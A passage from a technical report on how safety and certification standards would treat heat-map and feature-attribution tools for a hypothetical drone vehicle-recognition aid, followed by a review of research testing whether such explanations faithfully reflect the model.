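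For the drone aid, a heat map is the right type of output to support the claim that certain pixels raised the score in one frame. The claim that mud causes the aid to label civilian trucks military needs a different type of evidence, because it concerns how the aid's labels change when the mud changes. Developers can test that claim by filming the same trucks on wet and dry ground.

### Heat maps as verification tools

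A heat-map generator serves as a verification tool when a tester uses it to check whether a network relies on mud, because the tester is using it to find faults in something else. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes DO-178C as requiring tool qualification to provide "confidence at least equivalent to that of the processes" that the tool eliminates, reduces or automates. The requirement applies when nobody verifies the tool's output. FAS, a forum of aviation software specialists, adds that a tool needs no qualification if the team does not use it to show compliance with an objective. Developers could therefore look for defects with an unqualified heat-map generator, provided the repaired network still went through all the usual tests.

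DO-178C sorts tools by the harm they could do:

- Criterion 1 covers a tool whose output becomes part of the airborne software, so that it could insert an error.
- Criterion 2 covers a tool that automates a check and could miss an error, and whose results the team also uses to justify dropping or reducing other work.
- Criterion 3 covers a tool that could miss an error but does not justify dropping any other work.

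The criterion and the software's own level together give a tool qualification level, from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5.

| | Software level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: could miss an error, and replaces other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3: could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

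If testers fly all six trials and file the heat maps as evidence for one further objective, the generator meets criterion 3 and needs TQL-5. If they cancel two trials because of the maps, the same generator meets criterion 2 because its results replace other tests, and it needs TQL-4 for software at level A or B. Criterion 1 would probably apply if a script used the maps to choose training images, or to penalise the network during training for relying on pixels outside the vehicle, because the maps would then affect the network's weights. At level A, the generator would then need TQL-1.

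*FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (FAS, 2020) clarifies that a tool at TQL-1 to TQL-4 needs its own qualification plan, but a TQL-5 tool does not. Quality assurance applies at every level. Cancelling the trials therefore adds work to the qualification, though much less than criterion 1 would.

The leniency towards verification tools makes sense for conventional software, because careful development should have left few errors for a tool to miss. A vehicle recogniser that gets 2% of its labels wrong certainly has errors. A certifier could therefore reasonably require more than TQL-4 for heat maps that replace trials of a learned model, although DO-330 has no rule requiring this.

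Applying the table to the drone aid also requires a software level, and DO-178C rates failures by their effect on the aircraft. Labelling a farmer's truck military does not endanger the drone, so a literal reading could put the aid at level E, for which DO-178C sets no objectives. AdaCore, a maker of software development tools, explains that DO-330 is not specific to any industry and that each field adopting it should set its own criteria and way of choosing levels. A defence programme could use the software criticality index instead, treating index 1 as level A and index 2 as level B. The drone aid, at index 2, would then need TQL-4 for heat maps that replace trials.

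### What a team would have to qualify

*ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a research tool that checks programs for errors, lists what DO-330 would require of the tool in a certified programme. The team would need a document specifying the tool's intended behaviour and the limits of its coverage, a plan for verifying the tool, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and control over which version developers use.

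The specification is the difficult part for a heat map. A contractor could specify only that the generator calculates the published Grad-CAM formula correctly, and pass even if the maps are unfaithful. The specification should describe what the testers rely on, for example that the map reveals when a network depends on the background. The team could check this with seeded faults, which are defects placed in a model on purpose. It might train several networks to rely on background mud and count how many the maps expose.

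*A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) points out that qualification also covers only a specific application and is the user's responsibility. A supplier can help with documents and test reports, but evidence from a radar recogniser would not qualify the same generator for drone video.

Retraining the network may also change the explanation tool, a problem that does not arise with most tools. Grad-CAM computes its maps from the network's own internal signals, so the network is both the thing under test and part of the tool. Under DO-330, as Zietsman describes it, a team can reuse an unchanged tool in an unchanged setting without requalifying it. In a new setting, the applicant must show that the setting is equivalent. If the tool changes, the team must analyse the impact and renew the affected parts of the qualification. A cautious programme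 would treat each retrained network as a changed tool and repeat at least some of the seeded-fault tests, which could be expensive if the contractor updates the recogniser every month.

### The car industry's scheme and IEC 61508

ISO 26262 places more weight on whether someone would catch the tool's mistake. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) works through the method for a verification tool. The team first rates the tool's impact for each use. The impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. For TI2, the team then rates its confidence that other steps would prevent or detect the malfunction, from TD1 (high) through TD2 (medium) to TD3 (low or unknown). The two ratings give a tool confidence level:

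| | Malfunction very likely to be detected (TD1) | Medium confidence (TD2) | Low or unknown (TD3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No impact on safety (TI1) | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| Could introduce or miss an error (TI2) | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. A heat-map generator that could miss a model's reliance on mud has impact TI2. If the full set of flight trials includes dry ground, the trials are likely to expose that reliance, which puts the generator at TCL1. If the programme cancels the dry-ground trials because of the maps, it removes the check that would probably have caught a wrong map, and the generator moves to TCL3 even though its code has not changed.

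For TCL2 and TCL3, ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool: confidence from past use, an evaluation of how its makers developed it, validation of the tool, and development to a safety standard. It favours the last two for the most safety-critical functions. Past use would be poor evidence for a heat map because users rarely find out that a map was unfaithful, and a lack of complaints might only mean that the maps looked sensible.

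IEC 61508 sorts offline development tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a text editor for requirements, produces nothing that contributes to the executable code. A T2 tool supports testing or verification, so its errors can leave defects undetected but cannot create them. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the executable code or its data. T2 and T3 tools need documentation of their behaviour and an assessment of how much the team relies on them and how they might fail. A T3 tool also needs evidence that it conforms to its documentation.

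Under IEC 61508, a heat-map generator used for testing is a T2 tool, and it becomes T3 if its maps influence training. It stays at T2 even if trials are cancelled because of its maps, since the classes depend on the tool's function. The extra demand on the tool is considered only when assessing how much reliance is placed on it, and the standard leaves that assessment largely to the assessor's judgement.

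| Use of the heat maps | DO-178C and DO-330 (software level A) | ISO 26262 | IEC 61508 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer hunts for defects and retests every repair | No qualification | TCL1 | T2, little reliance |
| Tester files maps as evidence for one objective and flies every trial | TQL-5 | TCL1 | T2, some reliance |
| Tester cancels trials because of the maps | TQL-4 | TCL3 | T2, heavy reliance |
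| Script uses maps to choose training images | TQL-1 | TCL2 or TCL3, depending on later tests | T3 |

These classifications are inferences, and another assessor might classify one or two cells differently. The largest credit would come from using explanations in place of a design review. *ISO 26262* recommends manual reviews of software design, but a person can review a learned model this way only if it is readable. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) suggested explanation methods as one way to do part of the verification that reviewers do on conventional code. A programme that did this for the drone aid would be relying on heat maps not just for two days of flying but for the upper-tier analysis that is so difficult to do on learned models.

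### Heat maps on the analyst's screen

An explanation shown during operation is part of the system, because a wrong explanation can affect a decision as directly as a wrong label. Assurance schemes for tools therefore do not fit it, and its assurance level should come from the hazard analysis of the aid itself.

The aid reached index 2 on the assumption that independent mechanisms, including the analyst, would stop a wrong label from causing a strike. Suppose the programme has no second sensor and argues that the analyst is an adequate safeguard because the heat map shows when a label depends on the background. Without the map, a cautious engineer would put the aid in category 2 and at index 1, which would add code analysis to the required tasks.

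In this argument, the aid stays at index 2 only because of the heat map. If the map is unfaithful, the programme has done index 2 work on an index 1 system. The map should therefore meet index 1, the level the aid would have without it. MIL-STD-882E does not state this rule, but it follows from how the control categories depend on safeguards.

An analyst with a misleading heat map may still catch some wrong labels by looking at the truck, so the contractor might object that index 1 is too strict. But if analysts without maps are a good enough safeguard, the programme can claim credit for their unaided performance and none for the heat map. Otherwise, the programme's argument depends on the map.

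The map is also not independent of the label, because the same network produces both. Under category 3, the analyst and the map should therefore count as one mechanism at most.

A comparison with IEC 61508 suggests that the analyst and the heat map together would be a weak safeguard even if the maps worked as promised. Under the earlier assumption, analysts catch 60% of wrong labels and miss 40%. If the contractor is right that heat maps raise the catch rate to 80%, they would still miss 20%. For rarely used functions, the standard's lowest safety integrity level allows failure on no more than 10% of the occasions when the function is needed, although the standard applies these levels to electronic systems and not to people.

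A programme that claims no credit for the heat map would still have to show that the map does no harm, or leave it off the screen, because convincing maps could lead analysts to accept more wrong labels.

Software might also act on the maps directly. For example, the aid could hide any label whose heat map falls mostly outside the vehicle's box, to reduce false alarms. An unfaithful map could then remove a correct warning without the analyst knowing. The generator would then be part of the recogniser's decision, so it should have the same index as the recogniser.

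The same Grad-CAM code can therefore need no qualification when a developer runs it on a laptop, TQL-4 qualification when its output is used in the test report, and index 1 treatment when its output appears on the analyst's screen. A contractor who has met the requirement for one use still has to meet the requirements for the others.

### How EASA grades explanations

EASA has no authority over military aircraft, but it has gone further than defence ministries in grading explanations. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, contains 19 objectives for explainability. They are proposals that applicants can use until formal rules exist.

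Nine of the objectives mainly serve developers, certifiers and investigators. They apply whatever the human's role, and EASA expects the system's criticality to determine how many a project must meet. An applicant has to identify who needs explanations and why, and document methods to meet those needs. The explanations should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and help show that there is no unintended behaviour. EASA's example methods include saliency maps, such as heat maps. The system also has to indicate the level of confidence in each output, monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain, and record the data that investigators would need.

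The other ten objectives concern the people who use the system. Here the need depends on how authority is divided between the human and the AI:

| EASA level | Role of the human user | Explanation needed during operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Works as before, with better information | None beyond existing interface rules |
| 1B, assistance | Makes decisions with the AI's help | Enough to use the output in a decision |
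| 2A, cooperation | Shares tasks with the AI in a fixed division | Enough to cooperate, without taking too long to absorb |
| 2B, collaboration | Shares strategies and tasks flexibly with the AI | Enough to negotiate towards a common goal |
| 3A, more autonomous | Overrides the AI only when necessary | Enough to override it properly |
| 3B, fully autonomous | None | None for users |

It is hard to tell whether the drone aid belongs at level 1A or 1B. EASA's examples of level 1A include a system that improves the detection of other aircraft on a flight-deck display, which is much like labelling vehicles in video. At that level, the aid would need no special explanation for the analyst. If its labels amount to advice on what to do, it belongs at level 1B and would need one. The level does not depend on how much credit the programme claims for the heat map, so a programme could classify the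 aid as 1A and still base its whole safety argument on analysts reading the maps.

EASA wants explanations for users to be understandable, relevant, timely, suitably detailed and valid. An explanation is relevant if the user can use it to judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. EASA suggests ways to meet most of these requirements, such as giving shorter explanations in urgent situations, but it suggests none for validity, the requirement closest to faithfulness. Objective EXP-17 is only that the applicant should ensure the explanation is valid for each relevant output, so a contractor would have to devise its own test to comply.

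Explanations cannot replace other assurance. EASA considers learning assurance, its set of checks on data, training and the finished model, a prerequisite for explainability. Where developers cannot understand a model's workings well enough, EASA's remedy is to add protection, such as monitoring the model's output and switching to a conventional backup.

A good explanation cannot make a system eligible if its criticality is too high. EASA will initially accept only applications whose machine-learning components contain no items at development assurance level A or B. It also rules out reducing the assurance level of items within those components. If EASA regulated the drone aid and rated its worst failure catastrophic, the aid would be ineligible however good its heat maps were.

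EASA's closest equivalent to the four-step procedure is its treatment of surrogate models, which are fast approximations of slower simulations. Engineers might use a surrogate only to explore designs and get their final results from the full simulation, or they might replace the simulation entirely, so that the surrogate's output determines those results. EASA expects a surrogate's accuracy to match the simulation's credibility, or the applicant to compensate for the difference. Similarly, a heat map used instead of a flight trial replaces something more reliable.

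### Civil standards still in draft

EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 and opened it to a three-month consultation, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported. The framework covers explainability and classifies AI systems by their level of authority and also by safety impact, according to EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. A second proposal would connect this general framework to existing aviation regulations. In September 2026, EASA still described the first as a proposal.

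Issue 03 of the concept paper is also unfinished. EASA (2026) released a draft in June and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and level 3 applications, in which the human user may be remote or absent.

*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), an October preprint, still describes the joint aviation standard ARP6983/ED-324 as a draft. A defence programme citing the standard in a contract would need to specify which draft and accept that the final text may differ.

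ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, in January 2024. It classifies uses of AI by whether the technology is part of the safety-related system, is used only to develop that system, or is outside it but could affect it. It separately addresses how far existing safety standards can cover the technology. The report discusses transparency and explainability as factors in risk, but a technical report cannot impose requirements. A three-part technical specification, TS 22440, is intended to provide them. The committee was still drafting it in 2025.

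The car industry has gone slightly further. ISO 21448, which covers hazards caused by inadequate vehicle functions rather than faults, recommends analysing whether a learned model bases its decisions on relevant data and not on artefacts. Teams can make that analysis a pass-or-fail test. For the drone aid, the test might require that no more than a set share of labels depends on the ground. A heat map could not provide the result until someone had shown it to be faithful.

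### The York pattern and the views of certification experts

At every assurance level, the programme has to include its claims about the explanation in the assurance case. Rhys Ward and Ibrahim Habli of the University of York published a reusable pattern for doing so in 2020. Its main claim is that the machine learning is interpretable enough for its intended context. Supporting claims are that the developers have chosen the right method and format, and that the explanation reaches the right audience at the right time and in the right setting. Ward makes similar distinctions in separate guidance, saying that developers mostly need an account of the model's general logic and end users need explanations of individual decisions.

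The drone aid would use Grad-CAM to show a coloured overlay to an analyst at a ground station receiving continuous video. The choices of method, format, audience and setting each need their own evidence. A survey of analysts might support the claim about format, but it would not show that Grad-CAM is faithful to this recogniser. The pattern helps an auditor see which claim lacks support. How much support is needed still depends on the credit the programme takes for the explanation and the consequences of a mistake.

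People who know both AI certification and explainable AI doubt that explanations can contribute much to assurance. For *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland between January and March 2024. All had worked on AI certification or explainable AI, and most had substantial experience of both. The researchers recruited them through their own networks, and two coders analysed the transcripts.

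The experts had successfully used explanation methods to find errors, check whether models behaved plausibly and understand data. They were much less confident about using them for certification. Some expected explanations to play only a minor part, because performance thresholds already exist or the methods are not robust enough for complex applications. Others thought anything that finds defects early belongs in certification, but only as a small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost all agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies.

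The experts also said that SHAP, which scores inputs using Shapley values, is popular because it is free and easy to use, even among people who doubt its reliability. A certifier who receives SHAP scores or heat maps should therefore not assume that the developer chose the method for its faithfulness. One expert hoped to correct models by feeding explanations back into training, which would make the explanation method a tool that can insert errors.

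Fifteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are among certifiers, and recruitment through personal networks may have favoured people who think alike. The interviews also predate the latest draft rules. They are more useful for identifying problems than for measuring opinion on explainable AI.

Two experts raised the most serious of those problems. Certifiers currently check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard, and assume that the evidence is correct. An explanation method can break that assumption, because an honest contractor may file heat maps that are wrong. Fresz and colleagues ask whether manufacturers should guarantee such evidence, which they consider hardly possible with current methods, or whether certifiers should examine how it was produced. Under tool qualification, the contractor would have to demonstrate that the heat maps expose known faults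 in this recogniser, and the certifier would need enough expertise to judge whether those faults resemble the ones that matter in service.

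## Whether heat maps and feature scores reflect the model

Researchers have tested attribution methods against networks with known faults, mostly on photographs and medical scans. The results vary with the method, and nearly as much with how the researchers run the test. Both kinds of variation arise from how each method calculates its scores.

### How the methods calculate their scores

The simplest heat map is a gradient map. If *f*(*x*) is the network's score for "military" on image *x*, and *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i*, the map gives that pixel the value

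∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ.

The gradient for a pixel is how fast the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. It can mislead about larger changes. Suppose the score rises by 0.8 as the ground goes from dry to half muddy, then stays level. On fully muddy ground, the gradient for mud is zero, even though mud raised the score by 0.8.

Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up gradients along a path. The user picks a baseline image *b*, often all black, to stand for the absence of any content, and the method moves in small steps from the baseline to the real image:

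IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

If the baseline is dry ground, the path passes through the half-muddy stage where the score is still rising, so mud is credited with 0.8. SmoothGrad, a simpler variant, reduces speckle by averaging the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the image.

Grad-CAM works on a late layer of the network, which produces a stack of small grids that each respond to some learned pattern. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, set out its two steps. For each grid *A*ₚ with *Z* cells, Grad-CAM averages the gradients of the class score *Y* over all the cells to get one weight:

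*w*ₚ = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*Y*/∂*A*ₚ.

The heat map is the weighted sum Σ *w*ₚ*A*ₚ, with negative values set to zero. Each grid gets only one weight, its average gradient, which combines the gradients for objects in different places. If a grid responds equally to two trucks, with a gradient of +3 at the first and −1 at the second, the average is positive. The grid therefore adds warm colour to both trucks, although its response to the second lowered the score. Klotz and colleagues cite a scene with five aircraft in which Grad-CAM picked out only one. A convoy in a drone frame would pose the same difficulty.

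SHAP scores each feature by its Shapley value. A feature can be a pixel, a block of pixels or a column in a table. For a set *N* of features, where *v*(*S*) is the model's score when only the features in *S* are present, the value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (|*N*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*N*|!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

summed over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. With two features, the formula is short enough to work by hand. Take an invented classifier that receives only the vehicle and the mud:

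| What is visible | Score for "military" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Vehicle only | 0.40 |
| Mud only | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Each weight in the formula is ½. The vehicle adds 0.30 when it comes first and 0.40 when it comes after the mud, so its Shapley value is ½(0.30 + 0.40) = 0.35. The mud adds 0.40 or 0.50, so its value is 0.45. The two values sum to 0.80, which equals the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither.

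This property is called completeness, and integrated gradients has it too. Some evaluations treat it as a sign of faithfulness, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that complete methods pass such a test trivially. Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to calculate. Thirty image segments have over a billion combinations, so SHAP software estimates the values from a sample.

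LIME builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network near one image. It cuts the image into segments, hides random sets of them and records the network's scores. It then chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

mismatch(*f*, *g*) + complexity(*g*),

with the mismatch weighted towards versions that resemble the original image. If *g* is linear, the coefficient for each segment is its score. A surrogate can be perfectly readable and still imitate the network badly.

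Apart from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, most of these methods require someone to choose what replaces a missing feature. In their radar study, Li and colleagues filled missing regions with noise instead of the zeros used in earlier work, because zeros resemble the dark shadow behind a vehicle. Hiding the ground with zeros could in effect have added shadow.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

The usual test of a heat map's faithfulness is to delete the highest-scoring pixels first and record how quickly the network's confidence falls. Testers also start from an empty image and insert the highest-scoring pixels first. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall steeply during deletion and rise steeply during insertion.

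Deletion tests can mislead because they create images unlike any the network was trained on. Klotz and colleagues covered part of a farmland image with a black patch, and the network's confidence in "agricultural land" rose from 0.90 to 0.99. With most of the image black, confidence was still 0.38. A deletion test would have counted the farmland under the first patch as evidence against that label.

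*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) compared seven heat-map methods on a test set of 116 breast scans and repeated the deletion test with different replacements for the deleted patches. The scores below are areas under the confidence curve, so lower is better.

| Order of deletion | Very dark patches | Darkest value in the scan | Patches removed inside the network |
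|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM was barely distinguishable from random order when parts of the scan were replaced with very dark patches, but clearly better than random with the cleanest form of removal. A contractor could therefore use the same network and scans to report either that Grad-CAM works or that it is nearly useless. HiResCAM, which drops the averaging step that causes Grad-CAM's problem with two trucks, did worse than Grad-CAM throughout. The cleanest removal is possible only in transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. The classifier was right on only 57% of scans, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to a more accurate classifier.

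Radar offers a military example of the same ambiguity. Shaya describes an experiment by Belloni and colleagues in which removing the clutter cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98% to 33%, almost as low as the 27% it scored with the vehicle hidden. The drop suggests heavy reliance on the ground, but a network that Shaya trained on the vehicles alone from the start scored 98.5%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the classifier was receiving images with a blank background for the first time, and the deletion test can't show how much.

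One remedy is to delete the top-scoring pixels from all the training images and train a new network on what remains. The altered images are then familiar to the network, but it is not the network the map explains. If a map correctly shows that a recogniser relies on the vehicle, a network retrained without the vehicle could still do well by using the ground, as Shaya's did, and the test would give that map a poor score.

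The 2025 review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* finds that deletion, insertion and retraining tests usually rank explanation methods differently. It also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd heat map that beat leading methods on existing measures. Anyone relying on a good deletion score as proof that a heat map reflects the model should probably check how Fake-CAM scores on the same test.

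Another common check compares the heat map with a box drawn around the object. This measures whether the map highlights the expected place, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that a faithful map scores badly on this check if the classifier uses the surroundings. The churned mud in the drone example is such a case. Even a well-placed map is incomplete because, as Fresz and colleagues note, a highlighted area doesn't show whether the network used an object's shape or its texture.

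### Randomising the network

Heat maps can also be tested without deleting pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and compared the heat maps before and after. Replacing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that stays the same cannot be explaining what the network learned.

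Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed, as they should have, but the maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, did not. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using the network. On drone video, an edge detector would crisply outline every truck, and an analyst might find those outlines very convincing.

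With integrated gradients, the ranking of pixels from most positive to most negative lost all resemblance to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But a person could still make out the bird's shape in the map, so someone comparing the maps by eye might have concluded that little had changed.

In a second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Integrated gradients still traced the outlines of handwritten digits, so its maps could have been mistaken for sensible explanations of a network that had learned nothing general.

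These tests remain useful because new methods still fail them. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that the maps from one of its own methods, SplitLRP, hardly changed when random numbers replaced the weights of the last three layers. The similarity scores were about 0.99 and 1.00, where 1 means no change. The paper adds that critics have found important shortcomings in the test. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to object detectors, which, like the drone aid, draw and label boxes. A programme office could ask its contractor to do the same at little cost, since neither test requires knowing the right explanation.

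Passing the weight test proves very little about an explanation method. A program that turned the network's weights into coloured speckle would pass without explaining anything, because its pattern would change whenever the weights did.

### Planting a false cue

The most direct test is to build a fault into a network and see whether the heat maps reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, they pasted a hospital tag onto every training image of a child before puberty, so the network could learn the tag instead of the bones.

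The researchers confirmed the fault before testing any explanation. They took untagged images that the network had assigned to other age groups, added the tag and counted how many switched to "pre-puberty". They classed a network as faulty if more than 85% switched, and as sound if fewer than 10% did for each of the planted cues (the tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background).

Four attribution methods then produced heat maps for both kinds of network. The researchers compared images using a measure of visual similarity on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the tag in the hand X-rays:

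| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's map and the tag's location | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network's map and the tag's location | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Maps from the faulty and sound networks, no tag in the image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

When the tag was in the image, the faulty network's maps highlighted it, but the sound network's maps did too, only somewhat less. For the dog photographs, the gradient method scored 0.71 with the faulty network and 0.76 with the sound one, so a developer could not tell from a highlighted tag which network had the fault. Guided Backpropagation was the best at finding the tag, but it had failed the randomisation tests and raised the most false alarms on the X-rays.

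The last row of the table represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal the fault in this situation. Their numbers are less decisive, because three of the four methods produced maps that were only weakly similar to the sound network's. But a real developer has no sound network to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenges the pessimistic conclusion by comparing faulty and sound networks in a different way, and argues that some explanation methods may be effective against unknown cues.

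None of the four methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it. Mud is somewhere between a tag and a blur, since it is visible but has no clear edge, and haze is closer to a blur. In a linked trial with 200 people, no type of explanation led participants to reject faulty networks conclusively unless the researchers had warned them about the cue.

The 2022 study did not include Grad-CAM, so its figures do not transfer directly to the drone aid, but they do suggest how to use heat maps sensibly. A developer who already suspects that a network relies on mud should run the maps on muddy frames, for the label that mud is thought to make more likely, and compare them with maps from a network known not to rely on mud. A developer with no specific suspicion should not be reassured by tidy maps.

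### When methods disagree

Explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction, so a tester who doubts one method may not be able to run several and trust whatever they agree on. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

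They then compared six methods on tables, news text and photographs. On news text, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top eleven words. On photographs, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had almost no correlation (0.001). LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well, with a correlation of about 0.90, when both scored large image segments instead of pixels. Both methods hide segments and fit a simple model to the results, so they may share mistakes.

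In a survey of practitioners, 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule for settling disagreements between explanation methods, such as picking a favourite, or no idea how to settle them. In an assurance case, a contractor could run six methods and submit only the most flattering map without lying, but an auditor would learn very little from it.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree. This might help users, but agreement that a developer has trained into the network is no longer independent confirmation that the explanations reflect the model.

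Retraining can also change an explanation even when no one has made a mistake. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and place every feature in order. The computer proof checker Lean has verified the result. Suppose military trucks in the training video nearly always have both a canvas cover and a high chassis. One training run may produce a network that relies mainly on the cover, and the next may produce one that relies on the chassis, so faithful rankings for the two networks would contradict each other.

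Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable feature rankings in 68% of them. They recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 trained models and reporting interchangeable features as tied. The averaged scores are a stable measure of which features such networks tend to use, but an aircraft carries only one network, and someone investigating a strike needs to know which features that network used.

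### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether anyone can use attribution scores to work out how a model would respond to a change in its input. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and also linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature's score depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients are both. For reasonably flexible models, which include most neural networks, any test based on the scores of such a method satisfies

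specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity,

where sensitivity is the chance of detecting a given behaviour when it is present and specificity is the chance of clearing a model that lacks it. Both are worst cases over all the models in question. Tossing a coin does equally well.

The two-feature classifier shows how this can happen. Here is a second invented network beside the first:

| What is visible | First network | Second network |
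|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Vehicle only | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Mud only | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value of vehicle | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value of mud | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The Shapley values are identical for the two networks. But if the truck drives away and leaves the mud, the first network's score drops to 0.50 while the second's stays at 0.90. A tester with only the SHAP scores could not tell which network would label an empty field as military.

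Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, with ten networks for each, because a theorem about worst cases might not matter for ordinary networks. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but were no better than guessing on images. The experiments tested whether small changes to a single pixel matter, which is harder and less useful than testing whether the ground matters. The theorem doesn't apply to Grad-CAM because it is not complete.

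*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) supports the same conclusion for language models. It compares SHAP scores for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of altering those features directly. The correlation was only 0.26 to 0.28 for how much a feature mattered, and there was no statistically significant agreement on whether a feature pushed the output up or down.

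Bilodeau and colleagues recommend skipping the scores and running the model many times on altered inputs. Suppose a model's output cannot change by more than *L* for each unit of change in the input, and a tester wants to know whether moving one feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε. After *n* random trials, the chance of detecting such a dependence is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ.

With ε at 1%, δ at 5% and *L* equal to 1, five trials give a 92% chance. A similar guarantee for ten pixels at once takes about 20,000 trials, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Treating all the ground as one feature, as Shaya's blanking test does, keeps the number of trials low. The weak point is *L*, since usually nobody knows how abruptly a vehicle recogniser's output can change.

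### Defects the methods have found

Despite these problems, attribution methods have helped people find real faults. LIME showed that a network distinguished wolves from other animals by the snow behind them. In radar, tests that don't depend on Grad-CAM, including Shaya's, have supported Heiligers and Huizing's Grad-CAM finding about clutter.

In the Shapley study of radar networks, Li and colleagues suspected that the networks were using the ratio of the vehicle's brightness to the ground's, which differed between vehicle types in the same way in training and test images. When they varied that ratio at random, the share of the score due to clutter fell, though networks with many learned weights still used the texture of the ground. The scores led to a prediction that changing the images confirmed, which is much stronger evidence than a map alone.

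However, Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with finding the problem first. In 2004 and 2005, about a decade before Grad-CAM existed, they showed that recognition methods were exploiting the clutter in this dataset.

Since its discovery, the fault has also appeared in a newer network, SARATR-X, which was pre-trained on about 180,000 radar images. Shaya tested it in the hope that it would rely more on the vehicles. SARATR-X scored 99.1% on the usual benchmark, the same as a network pre-trained on photographs. With the vehicles removed, it scored 79.2% and the other network scored 73.3%, so SARATR-X was better at using the ground.

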